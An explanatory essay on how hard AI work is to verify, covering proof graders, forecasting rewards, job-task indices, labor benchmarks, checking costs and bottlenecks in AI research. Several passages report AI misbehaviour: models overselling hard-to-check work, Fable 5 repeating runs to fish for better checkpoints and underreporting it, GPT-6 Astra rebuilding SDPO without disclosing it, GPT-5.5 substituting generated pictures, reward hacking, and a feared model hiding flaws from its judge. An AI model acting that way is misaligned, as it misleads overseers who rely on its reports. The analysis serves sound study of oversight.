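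DeepSeek described its own method four months later. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models rewarded for correct final answers had not learned to judge proofs and often accepted obviously flawed ones. DeepSeek therefore trained a grader first. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the grader earned a higher reward the closer its score came to theirs.

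The grader could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws it reported, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. When DeepSeek added that check to the reward, the average quality of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before.

The model that writes proofs also has to assess its own work. Ignoring a requirement about format, its reward is:

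reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of self-assessment

A model that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it accurately describes the proof's flaws, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. Redwood Research has complained that models oversell hard-to-check work, so this kind of reward could be useful well beyond mathematics if developers can train a good enough grader.

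As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot. DeepSeek ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the checking model to test whether the flaws it found were real. A proof received the lowest score from these runs if several reports giving that score held up, and full marks if no run found a real flaw. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human graders entirely. Mathematicians checked the final model's proofs, which solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

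This shows that developers can build a checker for work that previously needed an expert. But olympiad proofs are among the easier kinds of hard-to-verify work. Experts usually agree on them after a few hours, and somebody could in principle translate any correct proof into a form a proof assistant accepts. Experts may still disagree about a business strategy or a research program after years of argument, so it isn't clear whose scores a grader should learn to match.

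### Learning from delayed outcomes

Some work is hard to verify only at first. For example, nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known. Developers can avoid the wait by asking a model about events that have already happened, but only after its training data ends.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this with questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model received some news headlines and gave a probability p. Its reward was −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This reward favors honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% gets an average reward of −0.21, while a forecast of 100% gets −0.30.

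Training reduced the average penalty of a 14-billion-parameter model from 0.215 to 0.190 when the researchers combined seven of its forecasts. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202. The betting market scored 0.151, so training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market.

The standard version of GRPO worked badly here because dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks the penalty for rare but very large mistakes. The model became overconfident, and 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Removing the division reduced that share to 8%, but some answers then contained gibberish.

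In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn news articles into about 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model they trained had to answer each question and estimate how likely its answer was to be right. Rewarding only well-judged probabilities encouraged the model to avoid difficult questions, and it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%.

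The resulting 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as much larger ones. Its confidence also became more accurate on tests of factual knowledge, science and general reasoning, none of which involved forecasting. This transfer is useful because good judgment includes knowing how much to trust one's own answer. Chandak and colleagues left out longer forecasts because it was unclear how to grade them.

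Outcomes are also a noisy reward. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast can be wrong, and considers rubrics as a source of earlier feedback. Luck largely averages out over thousands of forecasts, but it can't for one-off decisions.

Acting on a forecast is harder still, because each decision changes what happens next. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tests this in a simulated food wholesaler. A model buys stock for 90 days, and customers gradually order less if their orders arrive short. Only 3 of 16 leading models made more money on average than a simple fixed buying rule.

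The models often identified a problem without acting on it. They wrote down a demand forecast in 136 cases, and in 107 of those they stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. Poor deliveries drove customers away in 323 simulated quarters. The models noted this link in writing in 69 of those quarters, and they protected all their customers within three days of noting it in only 12 of those 69.

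Bansal and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter model, starting it partway through other models' simulated quarters so it could practice on realistic situations. Training made the model much steadier on a business it had never seen. It reversed decisions it had made to protect customers 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8, and the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Profit rose by an average of $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the true gain could easily be zero. The trained model still lost an average of $4,495 per quarter.

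The improvement is more in reliability than in business sense. It also required a simulator that could restart the business from any morning. Patel considers such a simulator essential, and real companies don't have one.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Most of these methods assume a judge can recognize better work than the model currently produces. AI safety researchers have argued about this for years, because it affects whether people can safely hand AI safety research to AI. Paul Christiano, who co-proposed having AI systems debate each other, thinks checking work is usually easier than doing it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this is wrong for much of the work that matters.

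In *my ai model delta compared to christiano*, Wentworth argues that most things in his house are worse than they should be in ways he wouldn't notice without a lot of research. Their makers have little reason to fix faults that buyers can't see. He expects people who delegate safety research to AI to have the same trouble, since they don't know what to look for. He gives the example of a contractor who sends back a large piece of code. Describing what the code should do precisely enough for a program to verify it might take as much work as writing it.

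One reply is that a buyer doesn't need the best possible refrigerator, only a better one than they could build. Christiano also stresses that the person who delegates can choose what to accept. No program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but it is easy to write a program that obviously will stop. Likewise, a customer can reject a contractor's work if it is too complicated to check and ask for something simpler.

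Partial checking works less well against an adversary. If bugs occur at random, a reviewer who carefully reads 90% of a program can catch about 90% of them. But somebody who knows which 10% the reviewer skips can hide a flaw there every time.

Christiano proposes having another AI search for the flaw and report it. Wentworth doubts that people can always tell when such a report is right, and cites juries, which hear both sides and are still unreliable. He adds that the lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence that they can, since people would tend not to notice the flaws that are hardest to verify. Fixing every reported flaw also doesn't prove that none remain.

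The experiments partly support Christiano. Motwani and colleagues had a model write several stories and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. A stronger model preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model. DeepSeek's results also fit Christiano's view that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, although its models judged proofs poorly until they were specially trained.

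Other results support Wentworth. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied left out important faults, and the model got worse in those respects, much as he would predict. Training can also make a model behave something like an adversary, even without any intent to deceive. A judge that could pick the better of two ordinary stories became less reliable after the model was trained for a few hundred steps to satisfy it.

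None of these experiments involved a model that deliberately hid flaws from its judge, which is the case that worries Wentworth most. DeepSeek's most demanding test accepted a proof only after 64 attempts to find a fault had failed, but the model that wrote the proof also made all 64 attempts. A model trying to deceive its reviewers would have a strong incentive to put an error where its own checks would miss it.

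## How much paid work is verifiable?

Nobody has a sound estimate of how much paid work people can easily check. Economists have scored thousands of job tasks for how well AI might do them, but their studies don't separately measure how hard the work is to check. A good estimate would help explain why, as Lee observes, AI doesn't seem close to transforming law, architecture or sales the way it is transforming programming.

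### Scoring every job in the economy

Most of these studies start from O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations through short statements of what workers do. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, come closest to measuring verifiability. They estimated how easily developers could use reinforcement learning to train a model for each of 17,951 tasks:

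1. Gemini 3.8 Flash decided whether each task requires a physical body. It put 43.9% of the tasks in this group, and they all received a score of zero.
2. It rated the remaining, digital tasks from 1 to 10 on eight properties. One was how objectively somebody can verify the result. Others included how cheaply software can simulate the work and how quickly feedback arrives.
3. The researchers averaged the eight ratings and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 100.
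4. They averaged the scores for each occupation, giving more weight to its more important tasks.

Data-entry keyers ranked highest at 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks. Computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56, office support 53 and construction 8.

For verification alone, digital tasks averaged 5.2 out of 10. Only one other property, how little a task varies from one occasion to the next, averaged lower. The published quartiles imply that between a quarter and a half of digital tasks scored 7 or more for verification, or 14% to 28% of all the tasks.

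That range is a poor estimate of the verifiable share of paid work. The researchers told Gemini to consider methods that might plausibly exist within five years, including AI judges, so a high rating doesn't mean anyone can check the task easily now. The range also leaves out physical work, much of which is easy to check, such as washing dishes. And it counts statements rather than hours or wages, so a task that takes ten minutes a week counts as much as one that takes three days. Two other models ranked occupations almost identically, but nobody compared the ratings with human judgments of how hard each task is to check.

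The overall index is even less suitable for measuring verifiability. A task that scored 2 for verification and 8 for everything else would score 69 out of 100 overall, about the average for insurance claims clerks. Marriage therapists and mental health counselors score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation, although the researchers give psychotherapy as an example of work whose results professionals dispute.

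Such lopsided ratings are probably uncommon, because the ratings for the eight properties mostly rose and fell together, with a single factor accounting for 69% of the variation. This may be because work that is easy to check also tends to be easy to simulate, or because an overall assessment of each task influenced all eight of Gemini's ratings.

Other ways of scoring the same database give very different results. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, executives have the lowest average score of any seniority level. But *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025), which uses properties such as tacit knowledge and the amount of available data, ranks management among the occupations most exposed to automation. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) traces the largest difference between its own index and the leading one from 2023 to tasks that AI could do only with software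 nobody has built yet, and data can't settle how much credit those tasks should get.

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, separated producing work from judging it. A language model scored 19,265 task statements, and on average about 62% of the content of white-collar occupations was production and 38% was judgment. Both kinds of work can be easy or hard to check, so these percentages don't measure how much work is verifiable. For example, proofreading is judgment but fairly easy to check, while writing a business strategy is production and very hard to check.

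Gan also had four people score a random sample of 200 tasks. On average, two people's scores for the same task differed by 24 points out of 100. The model's scores were close to the average of the four, so they summarize human opinion reasonably well, but people disagree about what many of the statements describe.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI mostly improved steadily across a broad range of text-based tasks, with little evidence of abrupt jumps in small groups of tasks. The study collected more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks. If ease of checking determined which tasks AI learned, one might expect more jumps, though the researchers chose only tasks that language models could attempt.

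### Why job titles are too coarse

Part of the problem is that the statements are broad. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the example of a computer scientist's task, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That could mean fixing a bug that makes a test fail, or deciding what kind of computer a company should build. The same words can also describe different work in different jobs. A statistical assistant who prepares a report may only have to format tables, while a chief sustainability officer who prepares one has to weigh conflicting evidence and the interests of several groups.

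A single assignment can contain both verifiable and hard-to-verify work. Cunningham predicts that documents will come with checklists of what a language model has verified, such as that the citations in a legal memo are accurate or that a tax return follows each rule. A lawyer could then rely on the citations without looking them all up, but would still have to judge whether the client should settle.

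This matters a lot when interpreting test results in medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians who could use reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

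The researchers could mark these diagnoses because every case had a known answer. A doctor in a clinic doesn't have one, and how easily anyone can check the doctor's work varies from task to task:

| Part of a doctor's work | How somebody could check it |
|---|---|
| Calculating a drug dose | A program compares it with the patient's weight and the drug's limits |
| Identifying a suspected tumor | A laboratory examines a tissue sample, which takes days |
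| Explaining a vague, persistent pain | The doctor follows the patient for months and may never find out |
| Advising a frail patient about surgery | Nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out, and patients value the risks differently |

The study is strong evidence that AI can be better than generalists at diagnosis. But a clinic that used the system on equally hard cases would get a wrong diagnosis about one time in six, with no answer key to show which ones were wrong. A doctor could catch some of the mistakes by ordering a confirming test, which is often easier than thinking of the right disease. The study provides much less evidence about the last two rows of the table, where a confirming test may not exist.

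### Two tests of real work

Evaluators can test models on samples of paid work instead of classifying jobs, and ask people to judge the results. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, experts compare a model's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses whole projects that freelancers had sold on Upwork. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

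| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets and presentations | Design, architecture, video, audio, 3D models and data analysis |
| Judgment | Which deliverable is better? | Would a client accept the whole project? |
| Early score | 13.7% (GPT-4o) | 2.5% (best agent at launch) |
| Later score | About 74% (best model in OpenAI's updated results) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

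The GPT-4o figure comes from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The latest RLI figure comes from Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), which cites Anthropic's own comparisons and also gives 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

The gap was once much wider than the table suggests. When OpenAI reported about 74% on GDPval, the best RLI score was still below 5%. Newer GDPval results use a different scale. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Opus 5 was rated 1861 in August 2026 on GDPval-AA v2, a separately run version, over 100 points ahead of Fable 5. Under the standard Elo formula, a 100-point lead means judges would prefer the stronger model's work about 64% of the time. The rating alone doesn't show how often either model matches a professional.

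Scores on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* are lower partly because its projects are long and have many parts. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours, though half took 11.5 hours or less. A report with one weak paragraph can still beat a professional's, but a client is unlikely to accept an architectural plan with a missing file.

The RLI also requires models to use professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The pictures looked good, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 made one of them with an image generator. The 3D model was crude and untextured.

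Many of the failures in the RLI's early results had more to do with using software and finishing the job than with the difficulty of judging the result. Reviewers found incomplete deliverables, such as videos that stopped too early, in 35.7% of failed projects, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%. A simple program could detect an empty file. The few successes included logos and advertisements, whose quality depends on taste. These details fit badly with the explanation in Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, which presents the early results as part of a wider pattern in which AI improves fast where work is easy to check and slowly where checks are weak or delayed.

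The rapid rise in RLI scores is also evidence against a long stagnation in work that programs can't grade. Scale Labs considers the RLI's projects too complex for automatic judging, yet the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Some of that gain came from better test conditions. The original agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5, which scored 15.8% in July, could spend up to $150 and had better tools and a separate AI critic that sent work back for revision. But companies can make the same changes, so they count as real progress in what AI can deliver.

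Neither test covers a whole job. The RLI excludes projects that involve talking to the client and projects that take a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can replace a profession. Fable 5.2, for example, had the best RLI score but fell short of the standard for employees in Hong's tests at Epoch AI.

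### The cost of checking

A client who hires an AI for a project it completes 41% of the time has to check whether it succeeded. The time spent checking can determine whether using AI is worthwhile.

Suppose a report takes a person ten hours to write and three hours to check. If AI writes it almost instantly and the person only has to check it, the work takes three hours instead of ten. AI therefore saves at most 70% of the labor, however cheap or fast it becomes. (If a colleague would have checked a human's report anyway, the total falls from 13 hours to three, a saving of 77%.)

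The saving is smaller when some drafts are unusable. If a share p of drafts is good enough and the AI writes a new draft after each failure, the average checking time is 3/p hours. If the person instead writes the report themselves when the first draft fails, the average total time is 3 + 10(1 − p) hours.

| Share of drafts that are good enough | Saving if AI tries again | Saving if a person takes over |
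|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 75% | 60% | 45% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% |

Both methods break even when 30% of drafts are good enough, because checking takes 30% as long as writing. In general, AI saves labor only if:

checking time < writing time × share of drafts that are good enough

The same rule shows why the rise in RLI scores matters. For a project that takes a professional 11.5 hours, a success rate of 2.5% would justify only 17 minutes of checking. At 15.8%, it would justify about 1 hour 49 minutes, and at 41.3%, about 4 hours 45 minutes. A project can therefore become worth giving to AI quite suddenly, even if AI improves gradually. The calculation ignores the cost of the AI and assumes that the check catches every bad result.

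Having many attempts to choose from is also worth more when checking them is cheap. Cunningham shows this with a model in which someone pays to learn the value of each idea. Suppose each idea has a one in ten chance of being worth $100 and is otherwise worth nothing, and a person checks ideas one at a time until a good one turns up. If each check costs $1, having ten ideas instead of one raises the expected profit from $9 to about $59. If each check costs $5, the expected profit rises from $5 to about $33. At $10 a check, the expected profit is zero however many ideas there are.

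AI makes ideas and drafts abundant, so the people who can check them become the scarce resource. Gan expresses this with a formula for the share of checking that gets done when there are too few reviewers:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × V/(κG)

Suppose a team produces 40 reports a week. Programs can do 20% of the checking, and reviewers need three hours per report to do the rest. With 60 reviewer hours, the team has half the 120 it needs, so 60% of the checking gets done. If AI doubles the number of reports to 80 and reviewer hours stay the same, that share falls to 40%. The team now checks the equivalent of 32 reports instead of 24, but the unchecked amount triples from 16 to 48. If programs could do all the checking, the extra reports would cause no backlog.

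Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this shortage to shape the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating work keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall. So the gap widens between what AI can do and what people can afford to check, and money shifts toward whoever can supply trustworthy checks or insure customers against bad results.

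They also warn that companies may find it profitable to leave AI's work unchecked. Suppose checking a report costs a company $300, and one unchecked report in 20 contains an error that costs the company $2,000. Unchecked errors then cost it an average of $100 per report, so it saves $200 per report by skipping the check. If each error also costs customers $8,000, the average combined loss is $500 per report, more than the check would have cost. Making the company pay for its customers' losses would give it a reason to check.

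Cunningham is more optimistic that checking will also become cheaper, because he thinks language models may turn out to be relatively better at reviewing papers than at writing them. Catalini and colleagues consider AI reviewers a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the model it checks.

The RLI provides a test of this disagreement. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened each project and inspected it as a client would, and adjusted the judge to match human decisions about earlier models. With newer models, the judge accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human reviewers, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. The judge had trouble operating the professional software the workers used, so it could miss problems such as a picture that didn't come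 from the 3D model.

The results support Catalini and colleagues' doubts about trusting an AI's approval of finished work. But the judge ranked the models almost as people did, and AI critics improved the work before human reviewers saw it. AI can therefore reduce the amount of bad work that reaches people, even where people still need to make the final decision.

Science may already have too little capacity for checking. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier,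 later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck.

These are the scientists' own impressions. A longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily harmful, since researchers who can choose from 50 ideas may test better ones than researchers with ten. But the survey suggests that saving seven hours on reading or writing won't increase discoveries proportionally if the laboratory is already fully booked.

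Reviewers can also respond to a heavier load by checking each item less thoroughly. Gan found that the number of reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had kept pace with submissions, at about four per paper since 2021. However, the reviews had become shorter since 2022, and reviewers had become less confident in their judgments.

The number of reviewers may eventually shrink too. People often learn to judge work by doing it, so a company that gives its junior work to AI may train fewer people who can check it. Gan points out that the number of senior reviewers would not change until the missing juniors would have become senior. In his illustrative scenario, half of the eventual decline takes about another 21 years. It is too early to check this against data.

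## How much AI research is verifiable?

Some AI research is very easy to check, and some is very hard. A program can measure in minutes whether new code runs faster, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Nobody has measured how much of the work is of each kind. The proportions matter for forecasts of a fast takeover, among other things, because the parts of research that AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go.

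### The parts of the job

AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most also predicted that models able to pass the engineering tests of the time would speed up AI research significantly.

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, later made a more detailed inventory of which parts of AI research take few resources to verify and need few new ideas. He concluded that not much clearly qualifies. Most research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or the taste to think of an idea, set up the test and interpret the result. Infrastructure and efficiency work come closer but usually don't fully qualify.

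Epoch AI proposed a much more detailed list in June 2026, with over sixty tasks in six categories. It rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). These ratings describe how much AI already does, not how easily people can check its work. Epoch split tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, more finely than others because people disagree about them most.

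The table follows Greenblatt's inventory, except for the row on keeping computers running, which comes from Epoch's list. The verdict in that row is inferred from Epoch's description.

| Part of AI research | Is it cheap to check? |
|---|---|
| Writing fast code from a precise specification | Yes. A program can compare it, at small scale, with slower code that is known to work |
| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes |
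| Small experiments, such as trying out prompts | Yes, if a good and cheap benchmark exists |
| Keeping computer clusters and services running | Partly. Monitoring shows whether they work, but an outage is expensive |
| Optimizing full-scale training runs | Often not. Testing a change can require a very expensive run |
| Collecting data and building training environments | Unclear |
| Choosing directions and designing experiments | Usually not |
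| Interpreting results | Usually not |

It is unclear how verifiable the work of building training environments is, and this matters because RLVR depends on the checkers they contain. An environment can run without errors and still reward bad work. Greenblatt says it isn't easy to verify that an environment is reasonable, and he doesn't know how much harm it would do if a fairly large share of them were badly flawed.

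Evaluators have measured the tasks at the top of the table much better than those at the bottom. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to test how well models select experiments, notes that many benchmarks cover engineering skills but few cover the rest of AI research.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI makes a share s of the work a times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − s for the unchanged part and s/a for the faster part, so:

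speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does half the work 100 times faster. That work now takes half a day, but the rest still takes 50 days, so the project finishes only about twice as fast, in 50.5 days. If AI speeds up nine tenths of the work by the same factor, the project finishes about nine times as fast, in 10.9 days.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
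|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In computer engineering, Amdahl's law is the principle that the parts of a task that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use it in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* to argue that even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts of research that suit AI would make little difference overall if many bottlenecks remain and are hard to remove.

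If AI already does half the work 100 times faster, doing that half 1,000 times faster adds almost nothing to the overall speed-up, which stays at about 2. Doubling the speed of the other half as well would raise it to about 3.9. A modest improvement in AI's judgment could therefore speed up research more than even a very large improvement in its coding.

Unreliable work also lowers *a*. If a model instantly finishes a job that took ten days, but a researcher needs a day to check it, the job is only ten times faster.

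### Reorganizing research around cheap checks

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If one kind of work became 100 times cheaper, they would probably find ways to use more of it, such as running many small experiments instead of a few large ones. Greenblatt imagines an extreme case in which models do all easily checked software work a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, but are otherwise no better than those of early 2026. He expects that AI progress would accelerate massively, probably by a very different route from today's.

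A calculation with invented numbers shows when large numbers of experiments can make up for poor taste. Suppose one in ten of a researcher's ideas works, and each takes $2,000 of the researcher's time. Only one in fifty of a model's ideas works, but each costs $50 to produce. The average cost of finding an idea that works depends on the price of an experiment:

| Cost of one experiment | Researcher's cost per success | Model's cost per success |
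|---|---|---|
| $100 | $21,000 | $7,500 |
| $10,000 | $120,000 | about $500,000 |
| $100,000 | $1.02 million | $5 million |

The model is the better choice when an experiment costs less than about $440. Above that, its poor choices waste more money than its cheap ideas save. Greenblatt similarly says that using expensive resources more efficiently than the best human experts amounts to having research taste as good as theirs. Models were not good at deciding how much to use in early 2026. He found that Opus 4.5 used a little too few resources and Opus 4.6 a little too many.

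Training is unlikely to fix this directly. DeepSeek's training run used about 5.3 million attempts, and adding a $10,000 experiment to each would have cost $53 billion. Greenblatt thinks, though, that a model might learn to spend well on cheaper tasks and carry the skill over to expensive ones.

Automated research can already work well when experiments are quick and need little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measured. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU), and tried to improve the model's benchmark scores without making it less capable.

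The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. So when an experiment takes half an hour and a program scores it, experienced researchers' taste may add little. But eight hours is a short time to develop a training method, and people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them.

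Models may also be getting better at coming up with ideas when experiments take little compute. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved on an existing solution mostly by adjusting settings such as the length of training, while Fable introduced new ideas. According to the title, Fable also leads at specification gaming, which is another name for reward hacking.

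The remaining difficulty is that small experiments may not predict what happens in large models. Davidson raises the possibility that much progress depends on methods that only work at large scale. If so, researchers would still need expensive runs to discover those methods, and somebody would have to choose which runs to pay for.

### Can a model rediscover a real advance?

Epoch AI's test, *InnovationEval*, covers the whole research process from having an idea to analyzing the results. Owen and Bye asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a technique for the later stages of training a model. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

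Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it seemed to be copied from earlier methods and made training much slower. Adjusting for the extra training time lowers the figure to the 15% mentioned earlier.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best. Scores vary by chance, so picking the best run makes a useless method look good. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them.

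In the image-classifier contest, the organizers could prevent this by running every solution 200 times, which makes the random error in the average about 14 times smaller. That would be too expensive for experiments that cost thousands of dollars each, so a program can score those experiments, but not reliably.

*InnovationEval* is one of the few tests that require research taste, because the models had to decide what to try. But it can't separate poor taste from poor execution. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training but still didn't match it. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Since SDPO works, that looks like a failure to interpret results, but a bug in the code could also have caused them. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas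 and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

The test also covers only one technique, and its authors say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Other tests of whole projects have had similar results. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5 tried to improve on the baseline methods from five papers. It succeeded in only 1 of 15 attempts, but in that one it also outperformed the researchers' own solution, so it had some capability but was very unreliable. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that in November 2026 five newer models fell below the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research problems, with 12 hours for the work. The agents had to develop their own experiments and ways of measuring success.

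### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Even if AI can't yet do a research project on its own, it could make human researchers much faster. The best outside evidence is METR's assessment that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times).

The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found the index growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change.

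METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is harder to assess, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). That analysis might have shown whether research taste was limiting the company's progress.

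The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models rose by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Later adoption would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration since then. Outsiders can't decide between these explanations without the redacted evidence.

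If METR is right, Cotra's estimate implies that research labor must be about ten times as productive. By the bottleneck formula, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to help with at least 90% of the work, even if it does that part instantly. Work that is easy to check makes up far less than 90% of Greenblatt's inventory, so AI would also have to help with work that is harder to check.

So AI may also be speeding up work that is hard to check, Anthropic may have reorganized its research, or the tenfold figure may be too high. AI could help with hard-to-check work without having good taste, for example by gathering earlier results and drawing the charts so that a researcher reaches a decision in an hour instead of a day. This would fit with Newsroom America's report that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

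Earlier estimates were much lower. In April 2026, Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Either the situation changed very quickly or at least one set of estimates is badly wrong.

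### A randomized test

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, also measured the effect on researchers directly. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

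Random assignment makes this study better evidence of cause than the assessment of Anthropic. The participants also worked on the same task, so they couldn't save the easier jobs for AI. But the study compares a newer model with an older one, so 1.8 is the gain from upgrading rather than the whole benefit of AI. The task is also near the top of the verifiability table, because a program can time the script after every change. Participants needed some judgment to choose which changes to try, but METR had already chosen the goal and the measure of success.

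### The companies' own figures

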